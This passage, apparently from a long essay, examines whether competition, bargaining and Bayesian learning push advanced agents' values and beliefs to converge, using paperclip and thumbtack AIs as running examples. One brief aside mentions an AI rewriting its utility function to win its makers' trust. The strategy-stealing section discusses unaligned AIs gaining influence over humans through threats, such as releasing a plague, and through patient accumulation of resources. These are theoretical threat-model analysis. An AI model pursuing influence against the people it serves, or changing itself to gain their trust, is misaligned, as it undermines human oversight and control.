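The argument fails if one ability helps so much that having more of it always wins, whatever everyone else does. Agents with more of it would then keep their advantage even after becoming common. Intelligence is the obvious candidate. Humans are slower than tigers and swim worse than dolphins, but they can build cars and submarines. If a smarter agent could do everything a rival could do and more, the rival would have no safe niche.

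There are at least three reasons to doubt that intelligence always works like this. The simplest is that thinking uses resources, an objection a commenter also raised to Land's view. Suppose x units of intelligence bring in 20√x units of resources and use up 2x. The net gain rises to 50 at x = 25 and falls to zero at x = 100, so agents with more than 25 units of intelligence are worse off than those with exactly 25. But this alone doesn't preserve variety, because selection could still push every agent towards 25.

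Differences in position are a better source of variety. Someone much cleverer than the owner of the only harbour on a coast may know exactly how the owner makes money, but can't make money the same way without a harbour. Established agents can keep such advantages for a long time.

Specialisation can also sustain a variety of strategies. A person with more general ability than a colleague is not necessarily better at every task. This may be less true of AI, because a very capable system might be able to produce a specialist for any task. A single mind could then fill every niche with its own specialists, much as one body contains liver cells and nerve cells. Such an economy could contain an enormous variety of strategies while all its parts served one set of values.

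### Copying the method and keeping the goal

Mathematicians use an argument called strategy stealing to show that the second player can't have a winning strategy in games such as Hex. If the second player had one, the first player could make an extra move, which never hurts in Hex, and then use that strategy.

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Paul Christiano applies a similar idea to competition over the future. The assumption is that for any strategy an AI with unwanted goals could use to gain influence, a similarly sized group of humans could use an analogous one to gain about as much influence, in a flexible form that lets people decide later what to do with it.

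Suppose humans control 99 per cent of the world's resources and an AI controls 1 per cent. Jessica Taylor argued that humans could form 99 groups, each as effective as the AI. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI, so humans should keep 99 per cent of the total.

If the assumption holds for every goal, selection can't favour one goal over another. In the example at the start, the paperclip agents might be growing faster because they have better solar panels. The diamond agents could copy the panels, grow by 3 per cent a year as well, and keep their share. The two groups would then act alike for as long as the competition lasted, but they would still want different things.

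Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. Some depend on what an agent has to protect. An AI that wants paperclips could threaten to release a plague, but an AI serving humans has to keep them alive. Others depend on how willing agents are to take risks. If 1 per cent of agents credibly threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it, the majority can't copy the threat without risking what it wants to keep.

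Patience can also give a minority more influence than its share of resources would suggest. If an AI with 1 per cent of resources devotes all of them to gaining future influence, and humans devote only a tenth of theirs, the AI accounts for about 9 per cent of the total effort to gain influence. A majority could respond by taxing those who save, and in general it can stop a minority instead of copying its strategy.

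Christiano concludes that the assumption isn't really true but is close enough to use as a starting point. Wei Dai, commenting on the essay, doubted that humans could copy strategies too subtle for them to understand. Christiano expects capable AI assistants to find and judge such strategies on people's behalf, so his answer depends on whether people can build assistants that reliably serve them.

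### Which values might survive

Joe Carlsmith, in the July 2025 talk "Can goodness compete?", separates two problems that people often confuse. One is wasteful competition, such as an arms race, where both sides would prefer fewer weapons and so have a reason to make an agreement. The other is that some values might have a competitive advantage even when nobody is wasting anything by their own standards, and an agreement would not remove that advantage.

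Carlsmith also distinguishes the people or machines doing the work from the values that direct it. When a parent hires a guard for their children, the guard does the work, but the parent's values direct it. Carlsmith thinks human labour will eventually be unable to compete with AI. Human values could still direct the machines, but those values may themselves be a handicap.

His main example is an agent with "locust-like" values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose a paperclip agent spends a tenth of its resources on paperclips each year and invests the rest, while a locust invests everything. If both earn the same return, the locust will have about eight times the resources after 20 years. The paperclip agent could keep up by making no paperclips until the competition ended. But if the competition never ended, it would never make any, like the agent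 in the stopping game for which one more day was always better.

Sometimes even delay won't help. Carlsmith imagines an agent burning most of a galaxy's resources to reach the next galaxy 1 per cent sooner. A paperclip maximiser would not want to do this, because it needs the resources to make paperclips. It also can't persuade a locust, an agent that wants to burn resources, to slow down. Agents that refuse to lie, or that stop to consider whether they are making a mistake, could face similar disadvantages.

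How serious this is depends partly on whether physics favours defence or attack in space. One commenter on the talk put the chance that defence wins at about 80 per cent, and so estimated that unrestrained locusts would reduce the future's value by only about 20 per cent. Carlsmith is less willing to rely on such guesses. He also admits that the locust is a slightly unfair example, because he could choose the competitor that would cause the most trouble; a real competition might never produce one like it.

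Carlsmith also does not think competitiveness can always be measured on one scale. A shark would beat a gorilla in water but lose to it on land. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, there is no overall winner for selection to favor. A world of locusts might even contain changing varieties of intelligent life, and Carlsmith thinks it is an open question whether those life forms would be conscious.

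Millidge is more hopeful about what competition produces. He argues that human kindness and friendship evolved under harsh competition because groups that cooperate can beat individuals who don't. Anger helps people punish cheats, and curiosity makes them explore. Societies later turned such feelings into ideas like duty and justice. Since cooperation has evolved many times, he thinks competing AIs might develop values that humans would recognise.

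Millidge expects competition to produce cooperative values only under certain conditions. The agents need roughly equal power, opportunities for mutual gain, and ways to communicate and remember who cheated. Their ability to calculate must also be limited. A rule such as "don't steal" saves people from working out the consequences of every possible theft. An agent that could easily work them out each time would not need the rule, and would cooperate only when it benefited from doing so. On Millidge's account, more intelligence could therefore remove the values that competition had produced, which is a problem for the idea that smarter minds share values.

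A critic in the discussion of the talk thought Millidge was mistaking useful habits for values. As a child, the critic had learned to ask his parents for lifts, and he dropped the habit almost as soon as it stopped being useful. Agents that cooperate because it is useful could abandon their allies just as easily, whereas a real friend cares about the other person for their own sake. Another commenter pointed out that companies have reputations and make agreements, but a world containing only companies would be dead.

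Millidge agreed that competition does not always produce good values, but he maintained that it can, as it did in human evolution, and that cooperation may be a common result. He accepted that this cooperation might not include humans. History supports this concession, because people have cooperated on a huge scale while treating many other animals badly.

### Whether competition will keep changing values

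Competition might eventually stop shaping values. If AI systems learned to build successors with exactly their own goals, and to copy any successful method, each group could keep its goals while its abilities improved. The values that existed when this became possible might then last indefinitely.

To preserve their goals, agents would have to check their successors, which takes time. Suppose a careful agent needs 12 months to produce each new version of itself, including two months to check that its goal has survived. An agent that doesn't care what its successors want needs only 10. In ten years, the careful agent produces 10 versions and the careless one produces 12. If each version is 50 per cent more capable than the last, the careless agent's latest version will be more than twice as capable as the careful agent's.

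However, carelessness about passing on one's values has a disadvantage too, because careless lines can become careful. If each new version has a 10 per cent chance of becoming careful, only about 28 per cent of careless lines will still be careless after 12 versions. Selection may therefore favour a moderate degree of care. The right amount would vary, and would probably be lower where there are new territories or inventions to seize quickly, because delay does more harm there.

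Similarly, several colonies broke away from the countries that founded them but still spread their founders' languages and customs much further than a more cautious country could have. If AI systems spread like this, competition would continue to affect their values but would also keep producing new ones for selection to act on.

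## Bargaining between powerful agents: whether values merge

Agents that compete for the same resources can also make a deal. Some writers argue that very capable agents would go beyond making peace and adopt a single compromise goal, because fighting wastes resources that both sides want. If so, agents with different final goals could end up with the same one, even if none of them had discovered a truth about values.

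### Merging instead of fighting

In *The Hour I First Believed*, Scott Alexander (2018) imagines that humans build an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one that wants to turn it into thumbtacks. If they fought, each would risk destruction and have to spend resources on weapons. The winner might end up weak enough for a third party to conquer, and the loser might do enormous damage to avoid defeat.

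Suppose both AIs agree that the paperclip AI has a 60 per cent chance of winning. Alexander suggests they would both rewrite themselves into a successor that wants a 60–40 mix of paperclips and thumbtacks. He calls this a values handshake.

Say there are 100 star systems and a war would ruin 20 of them. On average, the paperclip AI would get 60 per cent of the remaining 80, or 48, and the thumbtack AI would get 32. Dividing all 100 peacefully in the same ratio would give them 60 and 40, so both would prefer that to war.

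Merging can be even better. Suppose half the systems in each territory can make either 2 units of paperclips or 1 of thumbtacks, and the other half can make either 1 unit of paperclips or 2 of thumbtacks. If the AIs divide the systems and don't trade, they make 90 units of paperclips and 60 of thumbtacks. A merged AI that used every system for the product it makes best would make 100 of each. The two AIs could get the same result by trading, but a merged AI would not have to negotiate each trade, and it would have no internal divisions for an enemy to exploit.

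The meaning of a "60–40 mix" is less clear, because the AIs can't simply use their chances of winning as the weights in a shared utility function. With weights of 0.6 for paperclips and 0.4 for thumbtacks, the successor would use each system for the product it suits. But with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, it would make paperclips everywhere, because one unit of paperclips would count for 0.7 and two of thumbtacks for only 0.6. A thumbtack AI with a 30 per cent chance of winning would rather fight than accept that.

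Each AI also has to be sure that the other has really changed. The other AI could show its source code, but the code might be fake, and an AI built from a neural network might have no separate utility function to show. The AIs could avoid part of this problem by building the successor together, since each would then need to check only the new machine before handing over its resources.

Alexander published the essay on April Fools' Day and presents it as speculation. He imagines superintelligences in different universes predicting one another's existence and joining a single pact to pursue an average of all their values. If the stronger members gave the weaker ones extra weight, as they would want if their positions were reversed, the pact would maximise the total utility of everyone willing to join. Alexander says utilitarians would call this the moral law.

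### Cooperation without contact

*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) develops a related idea in much more detail. It begins with a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who can't communicate each choose to cooperate or defect. Cooperating gives each of the other 19 players $2, and defecting gives the player $5. Whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by defecting. But each player gets $38 if everyone cooperates and only $5 if everyone defects.

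If the players know that they think about such problems in similar ways, a player who decides to cooperate has reason to expect the others to cooperate too. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff if deciding to cooperate raises the player's estimate of each other player's chance of cooperating by more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points. Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality. Decision theorists disagree about whether it is sound. Causal decision theory recommends defecting, because a player's choice has no effect on anyone else's. Evidential decision theory also considers what the choice indicates about the other players.

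Oesterheld applies this to a universe, or a collection of universes, so large that it probably contains many agents who reason as we do but want different things. For example, someone who wants only to reduce suffering might live in a place where little suffering remains. They could add 1 unit to their own goal, or 100 units to the goals of distant agents who value art and happy lives. An art lover in a world full of art and suffering might face the opposite choice. Both would be better off if each helped the other's cause, although they could never meet or check what the other had done.

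In the simplest version, all the agents make the same choice. Each can add b units to its own goal, or add c units to the goal of each of k others chosen at random. If they all help others, each agent gains kc units on average, so helping is better whenever kc is greater than b, however many agents there are. For example, an agent that can add 5 units to its own goal or 6 units to one other agent's goal should help the other agent.

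For more complicated cases, Oesterheld argues that every agent should maximise the same compromise utility function:

u* = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ

Here u₁ to uₙ are the agents' utility functions, and λ₁ to λₙ are their weights. The form comes from a theorem that goes back to the economist John Harsanyi. If a compromise ranks one option at least as high as another whenever every agent does, it is equivalent to a weighted sum of the agents' utility functions.

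If the agents favour their own goals, they miss gains. Suppose two agents each give their own goal a weight of 0.6 and the other's 0.4, and each can either keep 10 units or give the other 12. Keeping 10 scores 6 and giving 12 scores 4.8, so both keep. With equal weights, both would give, and each would get 12. Oesterheld had no general proof that such biased weights are inefficient. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, later proved that agents who maximise differently weighted sums miss gains from trade, provided that their contributions add up and the trade-offs between their goals are smooth.

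One forum commenter concluded that there is one optimal compromise morality, and that a person's own values should have very little influence on what they do, because those values are only one sample of the values in the universe. However, these results show that the agents should use the same weights, but not which weights to use. Similarly, drivers do better if they all use the same side of the road, whichever side it is.

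### Which compromise?

Suppose two agents can reach any deal on or below the curve u₂ = 1 − u₁², and both get nothing if talks fail. A deal is efficient if no other deal would make one agent better off without making the other worse off. Every deal on the curve is efficient, so the agents need another rule to choose one.

The Nash solution maximises the product of the agents' gains. Here the product is u₁(1 − u₁²), which is largest when u₁ = 1/√3. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could gain. Since each could gain at most 1, this means u₁ = u₂. A third rule maximises the sum of their utilities.

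| Rule | Agent 1 gets | Agent 2 gets | Weight on agent 1 if agent 2's weight is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Nash | 0.58 | 0.67 | 1.15 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.24 |

The last column gives the weight at which each deal maximises a compromise utility function. All three deals satisfy the requirement that both agents maximise the same weighted sum. Agent 1 prefers the Kalai-Smorodinsky deal and agent 2 prefers the deal with the largest sum, and rationality does not require either of them to give way.

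Which outcome has the largest sum depends on the units of each agent's utility function, so giving both agents a weight of 1 isn't neutral. Doubling every number in agent 1's utility function doesn't change what agent 1 would choose, just as measuring in feet instead of metres doesn't change how tall anyone is. But the outcome with the largest sum would then be the best possible one for agent 1 and would give agent 2 nothing.

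One proposed remedy is to rescale the utility functions so that they vary equally across the possible outcomes. Treutlein gives an example in which both agents score 0 if they pursue their own goals. Rescaling their utilities and maximising the sum selects an outcome worth −1 to the first agent and 3 to the second, so the first agent would be better off refusing to take part.

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions don't depend on the units, and neither leaves anyone in this example worse off than having no deal. They differ in whether outcomes that nobody expects to choose affect the result. Suppose a new law prevents agent 1 from getting more than 0.6 but leaves the rest of the curve alone. The Nash deal is still available, so the Nash solution doesn't change. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves to about (0.47, 0.78), because the most agent 1 could get has fallen. Some people will think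 the law weakens agent 1's position, and others will think that losing options it would not have received anyway should make no difference.

Treutlein prefers the Nash solution for agents who can't communicate. Several sets of plausible principles lead to it, so he thinks it could be a focal point, an answer people can expect one another to choose without discussion. It also emerges from a model in which agents take turns making offers and each refusal carries a small chance that talks will collapse. That model has only one equilibrium of the relevant kind, which approaches the Nash solution as the chance of collapse approaches zero.

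This is the strongest argument for a unique compromise, but the compromise depends on the bargaining procedure and on how patient the agents are. If two agents are dividing a sum of money, and each round of delay reduces its value by 1 per cent for one agent and 2 per cent for the other, the more patient agent gets about two thirds.

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, show how different ideas of fairness can prevent agreement. In one of their games, two agents get nothing unless they choose the same option. The first option gives them 4 and 1, which is the larger total. The second gives them 2 each, which is better for the worse-off agent. Choosing between the options by tossing a coin that both agents can see gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which have the largest product. If one developer trains an agent to maximise the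 total and another trains one to help whoever is worst off, the two agents will choose different options and get nothing.

In experiments, learning methods designed to produce cooperation failed in games like this. Agents that could switch between fairness rules cooperated much more often, but they still sometimes failed, because agents that cooperate with a wider range of partners are also easier to exploit.

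### When a fight is worth the risk

A war leaves less to share, so afterwards both sides can usually identify a deal that would have been better. But neither side necessarily made a mistake by choosing to fight. Alexander's AIs agree about who would probably win, but real rivals may disagree and have good reasons to bluff.

Suppose the paperclip AI thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war over the 100 star systems, while the thumbtack AI thinks its own chance is 50 per cent. If the war would ruin 10 systems, the first expects to gain 63 by fighting and the second expects to gain 45, so no division of the 100 systems can satisfy both. If the war would ruin 20, they expect 56 and 40, so a deal is possible. Better information would help, but each AI might doubt what the other says about its weapons.

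Agents can also end up fighting when they know everything about each other except how the other will bargain. On the curve above, agent 1 could accept the Nash deal and get 0.58, or commit to demanding 0.9 and fighting if it is refused. Giving in would leave agent 2 with 0.19, which is better than the nothing it would get from a fight. The gamble is worth taking if agent 1 thinks agent 2 is more than 64 per cent likely to give in. Agent 2 could reason the same way, although it would need a chance of more than about 74 per cent because the Nash deal gives it 0.67. If each thinks the other is 80 per cent likely to give in, both will demand 0.9 and get nothing.

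An agent could avoid this by waiting to see what the other side demands, but if it always waits, it can't use a commitment to influence its rival. Greater intelligence doesn't obviously remove the problem, since a smarter agent has just as much reason to commit first.

A common proposal is for every agent to make fair demands and refuse unfair ones. This works if nearly all agents do it and have the same idea of fairness. Two agents could accept the same decision theory and still differ in how they model the situation or what they expect of strangers. The best way to bargain also depends on an agent's opponents, as it did for the hawks and doves, so agents that learned from different opponents could end up with different methods.

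Yudkowsky suggested a way for agents with different ideas of fairness to avoid war. Each first offers the deal it considers fair, then a series of deals that are worse for itself and slightly worse for the other side. An agent that considers (100, 100) fair might next offer (98, 99) and then (96, 98). The two should eventually meet at a deal that is wasteful but better than fighting, and neither gains by starting with a greedier idea of fairness. But an agent that expects its rival to surrender might refuse this procedure.

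War may still be unlikely. Fair demands are safer than greedy ones because more opponents will accept them. One forum writer who stresses the dangers of bargaining still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict overall.

### Choosing the answer others will choose

Agents might also look for moral rules that everyone could expect everyone else to accept. *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, by Andrew Critch, develops this idea from the economist Thomas Schelling's work on focal points. For example, two visitors who agree to meet in Paris but lose touch before choosing a place will probably both go to the Eiffel Tower at noon.

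Critch imagines asking members of very different successful civilisations whether stealing is good or bad. They can't communicate, but they all know that everyone is trying to give the most common answer. Any group that makes plans needs fairly stable expectations about who controls what, which gives a short argument for answering "bad". The arguments for "good" need more contrived assumptions. Most members could notice this and expect the others to notice it too, so Critch predicts that they would choose "bad".

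The essay's verdict that stealing is bad applies only when everything else is equal, and the essay does not claim that all beings agree with it or that stealing never pays. A civilisation could recognise "bad" as the common answer without endorsing or obeying it. For example, Critch remembers communities where everyone would have known to answer "bad" in a survey about premarital sex, although most people were having it.

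The thought experiment also gives everyone the shared aim of matching the others. Their agreement is therefore more like that of two chess players who both want to win than like agents with different goals coming to want the same thing. The choice of question also affects the result. One reader objected that some civilisations would treat stealing from their own members and stealing from outsiders as separate questions. Critch replied that theft between groups is still theft, on a larger scale.

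Wei Dai imagined a civilisation of countless AI agents serving one central superintelligence. These agents might take resources from one another whenever it was efficient, so the question of whether stealing is wrong might never arise. Critch answered that the essay doesn't assume that real civilisations are trying to agree on this question. His answer is a fair defence of the prediction, but gives such a civilisation little reason to care about it. Another reader, who had lived in Paris for most of their life, had thought of Notre-Dame as the place to meet, rather than the Eiffel Tower.

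Critch has also defended "acausal normalcy", the idea that civilisations with no causal contact might still reason about one another, without running detailed simulations, and work out which norms most of them would accept. His main candidates are norms about respecting boundaries, such as getting a civilisation's consent before visiting its planet. He does not expect AI systems to discover and obey these norms automatically, and he doesn't offer them as a solution to AI safety. He also leaves aside whether agents would value such norms for their own sake or only as a means.

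Norms like these would help prevent some conflicts, but they wouldn't settle the bargaining problem. The paperclip and thumbtack AIs could agree that stealing is bad and still disagree about who owns the star systems.

### Keeping a bargain and sharing its values

One can tell whether an agent has adopted a compromise as its final goal or is only acting on it by asking what it would do if its partner disappeared. Suppose an accident destroyed the thumbtack AI. A paperclip AI that had only signed a treaty would stop making thumbtacks once it was sure nobody would punish it, while the merged successor would keep making them because making them is part of its final goal.

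A values handshake can therefore produce agents that really share values, though each original AI accepts the change to serve its old goal, like the AI that rewrote its utility function to win its makers' trust. Oesterheld's agents don't have to change what they want. Someone who wants only to reduce suffering might spend years supporting art for the benefit of distant strangers, but would have no reason to continue after learning that the strangers didn't exist. While they cooperated, the two sides would follow the same decision rule but act differently, one producing art and the other reducing suffering.

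Oesterheld's argument also depends on the agents having different values, because if they all wanted the same thing they would have nothing to trade. *Convergence and Compromise*, from the research group Forethought, similarly distinguishes two routes to a very good future, widespread moral agreement and partial agreement combined with trade, and describes the second as more likely.

People can gain a lot from partial agreement. In a simplified example from Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal*, each person gets a utility of 1 by paying for something that only they value. If they all agree to pay for something they all value instead, each gets 1,000. They keep their private goals and would return to them if the others stopped contributing.

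Any compromise also depends on how powerful the agents are. If agent 1 could get 0.3 without a deal while agent 2 still got nothing, the Nash solution on the earlier curve would move from (0.58, 0.67) to about (0.69, 0.53). Agent 1 would get more because it had less to lose without a deal, even though the merits of the two agents' goals were unchanged.

The outcome also depends on who takes part. Treutlein shows that even under the Nash solution, some agents can sometimes do better by leaving the general agreement and making their own. A universal pact could therefore break up into several smaller ones, each with a different compromise.

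Merging can even make identical agents less alike. Suppose two copies of a paperclip AI explore different galaxies. One meets a thumbtack AI, and they merge into an agent that values paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. The other meets a much weaker diamond AI, and they merge into an agent that values paperclips and diamonds in an 80–20 mix. The copies began with the same final goal, but their successors would have different goals and would have to bargain again if they met.

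## Learners with different starting beliefs: whether opinions converge

The paperclip and thumbtack AIs would find it easier to make a deal if they agreed about who would win a war. The argument for convergence is strongest for questions of fact like this one, because agents with different goals still get their evidence from the same world.

### Two learners and ten observations

The standard rule for revising an opinion is Bayes' rule. In its simplest form it is:

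new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose two doctors disagree about whether a drug works. The doubtful one puts the odds that it works at 1 to 9, a probability of 10 per cent, and the hopeful one puts them at 9 to 1, or 90 per cent. They agree that a patient is twice as likely to recover if the drug works, so each recovery doubles both doctors' odds. They then watch ten patients, who all recover.

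| Recoveries seen | Doubtful doctor | Hopeful doctor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 90% |
| 1 | 18% | 94.7% |
| 3 | 47% | 98.6% |
| 5 | 78% | 99.7% |
| 10 | 99.1% | 99.99% |

Ten doublings multiply the odds by 1,024, so the doctors end at odds of 1,024 to 9 and 9,216 to 1. The gap between their probabilities shrinks from 80 percentage points to less than one.

Some of the old disagreement remains, because the hopeful doctor's odds that the drug works are always 81 times the doubtful doctor's. After ten recoveries, the doubtful doctor still sees a 0.87 per cent chance that the drug is useless, and the hopeful one sees a 0.011 per cent chance. If buying a useless drug would cost their hospital £1 million, the doubtful doctor would pay £1,000 to insure against it and the hopeful one would not.

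A third doctor, certain from the start that the drug could not work, would give it odds of zero. Zero times 1,024 is still zero, so no number of recoveries would change this doctor's mind.

### Evidence that drives opinions apart

The first two doctors converge partly because they agree about what a recovery means. Nielsen and Stewart's *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* shows what can happen without that agreement. In their example, two polling experts are forecasting a four-candidate election. Candidates 1 and 2 belong to one party, and candidates 3 and 4 to the other. The experts then learn that candidates 1 and 3 have won their primaries.

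| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 | Candidate 4 | First party wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A, before | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 42% |
| Expert B, before | 1/2 | 1/12 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 58% |
| Expert A, after | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 33% |
| Expert B, after | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 67% |

Both experts follow Bayes' rule exactly, yet the same news doubles the gap between their opinions. Expert A thinks the first party has picked its weaker candidate, and expert B thinks it has picked its stronger one. Opinions diverge in this way when the learner who is less confident in the claim thinks the evidence is more likely if the claim is false, and the more confident learner thinks it is more likely if the claim is true.

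Learners who agree on how likely a claim is can disagree about it after seeing the same evidence. Suppose a bet pays if a fair coin lands heads and a hidden marble is green, or if the coin lands tails and the marble isn't green. One person thinks the marble is 10 per cent likely to be green, and another thinks 90 per cent. Before the toss, both give the bet a 50 per cent chance of paying. If they see the coin land heads, the first person lowers that to 10 per cent and the second raises it to 90 per cent.

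In a 1979 experiment, people who disagreed about whether the death penalty deters crime read the same conflicting studies, and each side became more confident. The polling example shows that this can happen even when everyone reasons well, though these readers may not have. More evidence can close such a gap. Once officials count the votes, both polling experts will know which party won.

### Watching the same world for ever

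The best-known result about the long run is a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. Let Pₙ and Qₙ be two learners' probabilities after they have seen the same n observations, and let dₙ be the largest gap between them on any question:

dₙ = largest value of |Pₙ(A) − Qₙ(A)| over all events A

Suppose the second learner has not ruled out anything the first considers possible, and the evidence will eventually settle every question they are considering. The first learner must then assign probability 1 to dₙ shrinking to zero. If neither has ruled out anything the other considers possible, both must do so.

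QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* describes two learners estimating the bias of a coin. The sceptic initially expects heads one time in nine, and the optimist eight times in nine. After n flips with k heads, the sceptic puts the chance of heads on the next flip at (k + 1)/(n + 9), and the optimist puts it at (k + 8)/(n + 9). Their estimates therefore differ by 7/(n + 9), however the coin lands. In a simulation with a coin that favoured heads 65 per cent of the time, the difference fell from 78 percentage points to about 1 after 600 flips.

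However, the largest gap on any question was still 23 points. Learners can make almost the same prediction about the next flip long before they agree on finer questions, such as whether the coin's long-run share of heads lies above a particular value. By the lecture's approximation, the largest gap for this coin after n flips is about 5.85/√n, so it takes around 340,000 flips to fall to one point. The gap about the next flip takes only about 700.

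The theorem is also weaker than it seems. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) points out that, on its Bayesian reading, the theorem concerns only what a Bayesian believes will happen. The learner is certain of future agreement but could be wrong. The theorem also does not cover the simulated coin, because both learners spread their beliefs over a continuous range and gave zero probability to a long-run share of exactly 65 per cent. A different theorem guarantees agreement in that case.

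Nielsen and Stewart proved what a learner should expect when the condition only partly holds. Suppose Ben spreads his belief smoothly over every possible bias, so he gives zero probability to any exact value, including one half. Ann thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the coin is exactly fair, and otherwise agrees with Ben. Neither considers any finite run of flips impossible. By Nielsen and Stewart's theorem, Ann must give a 70 per cent chance to the largest gap between their probabilities shrinking to zero, a 30 per cent chance to it growing to 100 points, and no chance to anything in between. If the coin is exactly fair, Ann will become almost certain that it is, while Ben will still give that zero probability.

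Ann and Ben would both put the chance of heads on the next flip very close to one half, so they would accept nearly the same bets. A defender of convergence could fairly reply that their disagreement therefore hardly matters, but their opinions about what kind of coin it is would remain as far apart as possible.

Nielsen and Stewart also argue that rationality does not require learners to meet the Blackwell-Dubins condition. When the range of possibilities is continuous, everyone has to give some of them zero probability, and there is no obvious reason why everyone should choose the same ones. The philosopher John Earman suggested that agreeing on which possibilities get zero probability might help to define a scientific community. If so, some of the agreement among scientists is a condition of joining that community.

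### Agreement through conversation

The Blackwell-Dubins theorem concerns learners with different priors and the same evidence. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior but different evidence, and their estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the estimates, both know that both know them, and so on without end. Both must also apply Bayes' rule honestly, and this too must be common knowledge.

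Suppose Alice and Bob both start at even odds on a claim. Alice privately sees one observation that favours it two to one, which puts her at 67 per cent. Bob sees two separate observations of the same strength, which put him at 80 per cent. They tell each other only these percentages. If each knows what kinds of evidence the other might have seen, each can work out what the other did see. Both then double the odds once for each of the three observations and arrive at 8 to 1, or 89 per cent. This is higher than either percentage they exchanged, and they reached it without giving each other reasons.

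The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives a short proof of the general theorem in a talk, *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (2015). The proof uses the set of situations that remain possible given what is common knowledge between Alice and Bob. If Alice's estimate is common knowledge, it must be the same in every situation in the set, say 70 per cent, so the average over the set is also 70 per cent. For the same reason, Bob's estimate must equal the average over that set. Since they share a prior, the two averages are the same, so their estimates must be equal.

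In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson proved that two people can reach agreement without an impossibly long conversation. In his setup, Alice and Bob take turns announcing their estimates of some quantity between 0 and 1. To agree within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, they need on the order of 1/(δε²) messages, however much each of them knows. Agreeing within 0.1 with 90 per cent probability takes about 1,000 messages, up to a constant factor. Agreeing within 0.05 at the same probability takes four times as many.

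The bound holds because Alice cannot predict which way her own estimate will move next. If she could, she should already have moved it. The estimates therefore move at random. As long as the two are likely to be at least ε apart, the next message will probably move one of them by about ε, and an estimate can take only about 1/ε² random steps of that size before it reaches 0 or 1.

Few real arguments go the way the theory predicts rational disagreements should. Aaronson has seen two mathematicians argue at a blackboard and, five minutes later, argue even harder from opposite sides, as the theory predicts. Political opponents usually concede slowly or not at all. He thinks such conversations are easiest in subjects like mathematics, chess and debugging, as long as the question has a definite answer. The most persuasive examples in the argument for convergence come from the same subjects.

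Agreement reached this way can also be wrong. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) poses the open question of when the agreed estimate is approximately correct. The calculations are also hard. Aaronson found a method for agents with limited computing power, but its running time grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶), and for ε = 0.1 the factor 1/ε⁶ alone is a million.

Agreeing on what to do can take longer than agreeing on an estimate. In *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026), agents announce which action they expect to be best, and they may have to communicate an arbitrarily large amount even in games of low complexity.

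### Where a common prior would come from

Aaronson concluded that the common prior is the weakest of Aumann's assumptions. When five-year-olds go to Sunday school, the lessons partly set their prior over all possible religions, rather than adjusting a prior they already share with others.

The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson reply that people could treat everything that makes them different from one another, including genes and upbringing, as information. In their view, if everyone imagined the position they were in before receiving that information, they would have no reason to start with different beliefs.

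Aaronson took this argument seriously but asked what would determine the original prior. Human genes can't determine it, because an extraterrestrial could use the same argument and should reach the same prior. Nor can the laws of physics, because beings under other laws could use the argument too. Logic might provide a prior, for example by giving more probability to worlds that a shorter computer program can describe. But the length of a program depends on the programming language, so somebody still has to choose a language arbitrarily.

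### An agent that has to discover the rules

AIXI, the ideal agent behind the second and third steps of the argument for convergence, uses a prior of this kind. It treats each possible world as a program that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. Before it has any evidence, it gives a world ν the weight

w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν))

where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for that world. A world with a 10-bit program starts with a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit program starts with about one in a million. AIXI adjusts these weights by Bayes' rule as it observes the world.

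The choice of programming language makes little difference to an agent that only has to predict, because changing the language adds at most a constant to the bound on wrong predictions. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no similar guarantee holds for an agent that also has to act.

Suppose a machine has two levers. The left one gives an average reward of 0.2 and the right one gives 0.9, but the agent has only pulled the left. Its prior puts 99 per cent of the weight on worlds that behave normally until it pulls the right lever and then give no reward ever again. Even if the other 1 per cent of worlds gave the maximum reward of 1 from then on, the agent would expect an average reward of only 0.01 after pulling the right lever, so it keeps pulling the left. Nothing it sees can change its mind, because both kinds of world look identical until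 it pulls the right lever.

Leike and Hutter proved that for any computable strategy, there is a "dogmatic" prior that makes AIXI follow that strategy as long as the strategy's expected reward stays above a chosen small amount. In a task that rewards each correct guess of a binary digit, AIXI with such a prior could keep guessing only a third of the digits correctly forever, while random guessing would get half right.

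Unlike the doctor who started at zero, this agent gives some probability to every computable world. It learns to predict the left lever's rewards correctly and is mistaken only about the lever it never pulls. The Blackwell-Dubins theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will correct this mistake, because the theorem assumes learners see the same evidence, and agents partly choose their evidence by acting. Two agents with opposite dogmas could pull different levers forever. They might learn by watching each other, but not if each believed that the punishment applied only to itself.

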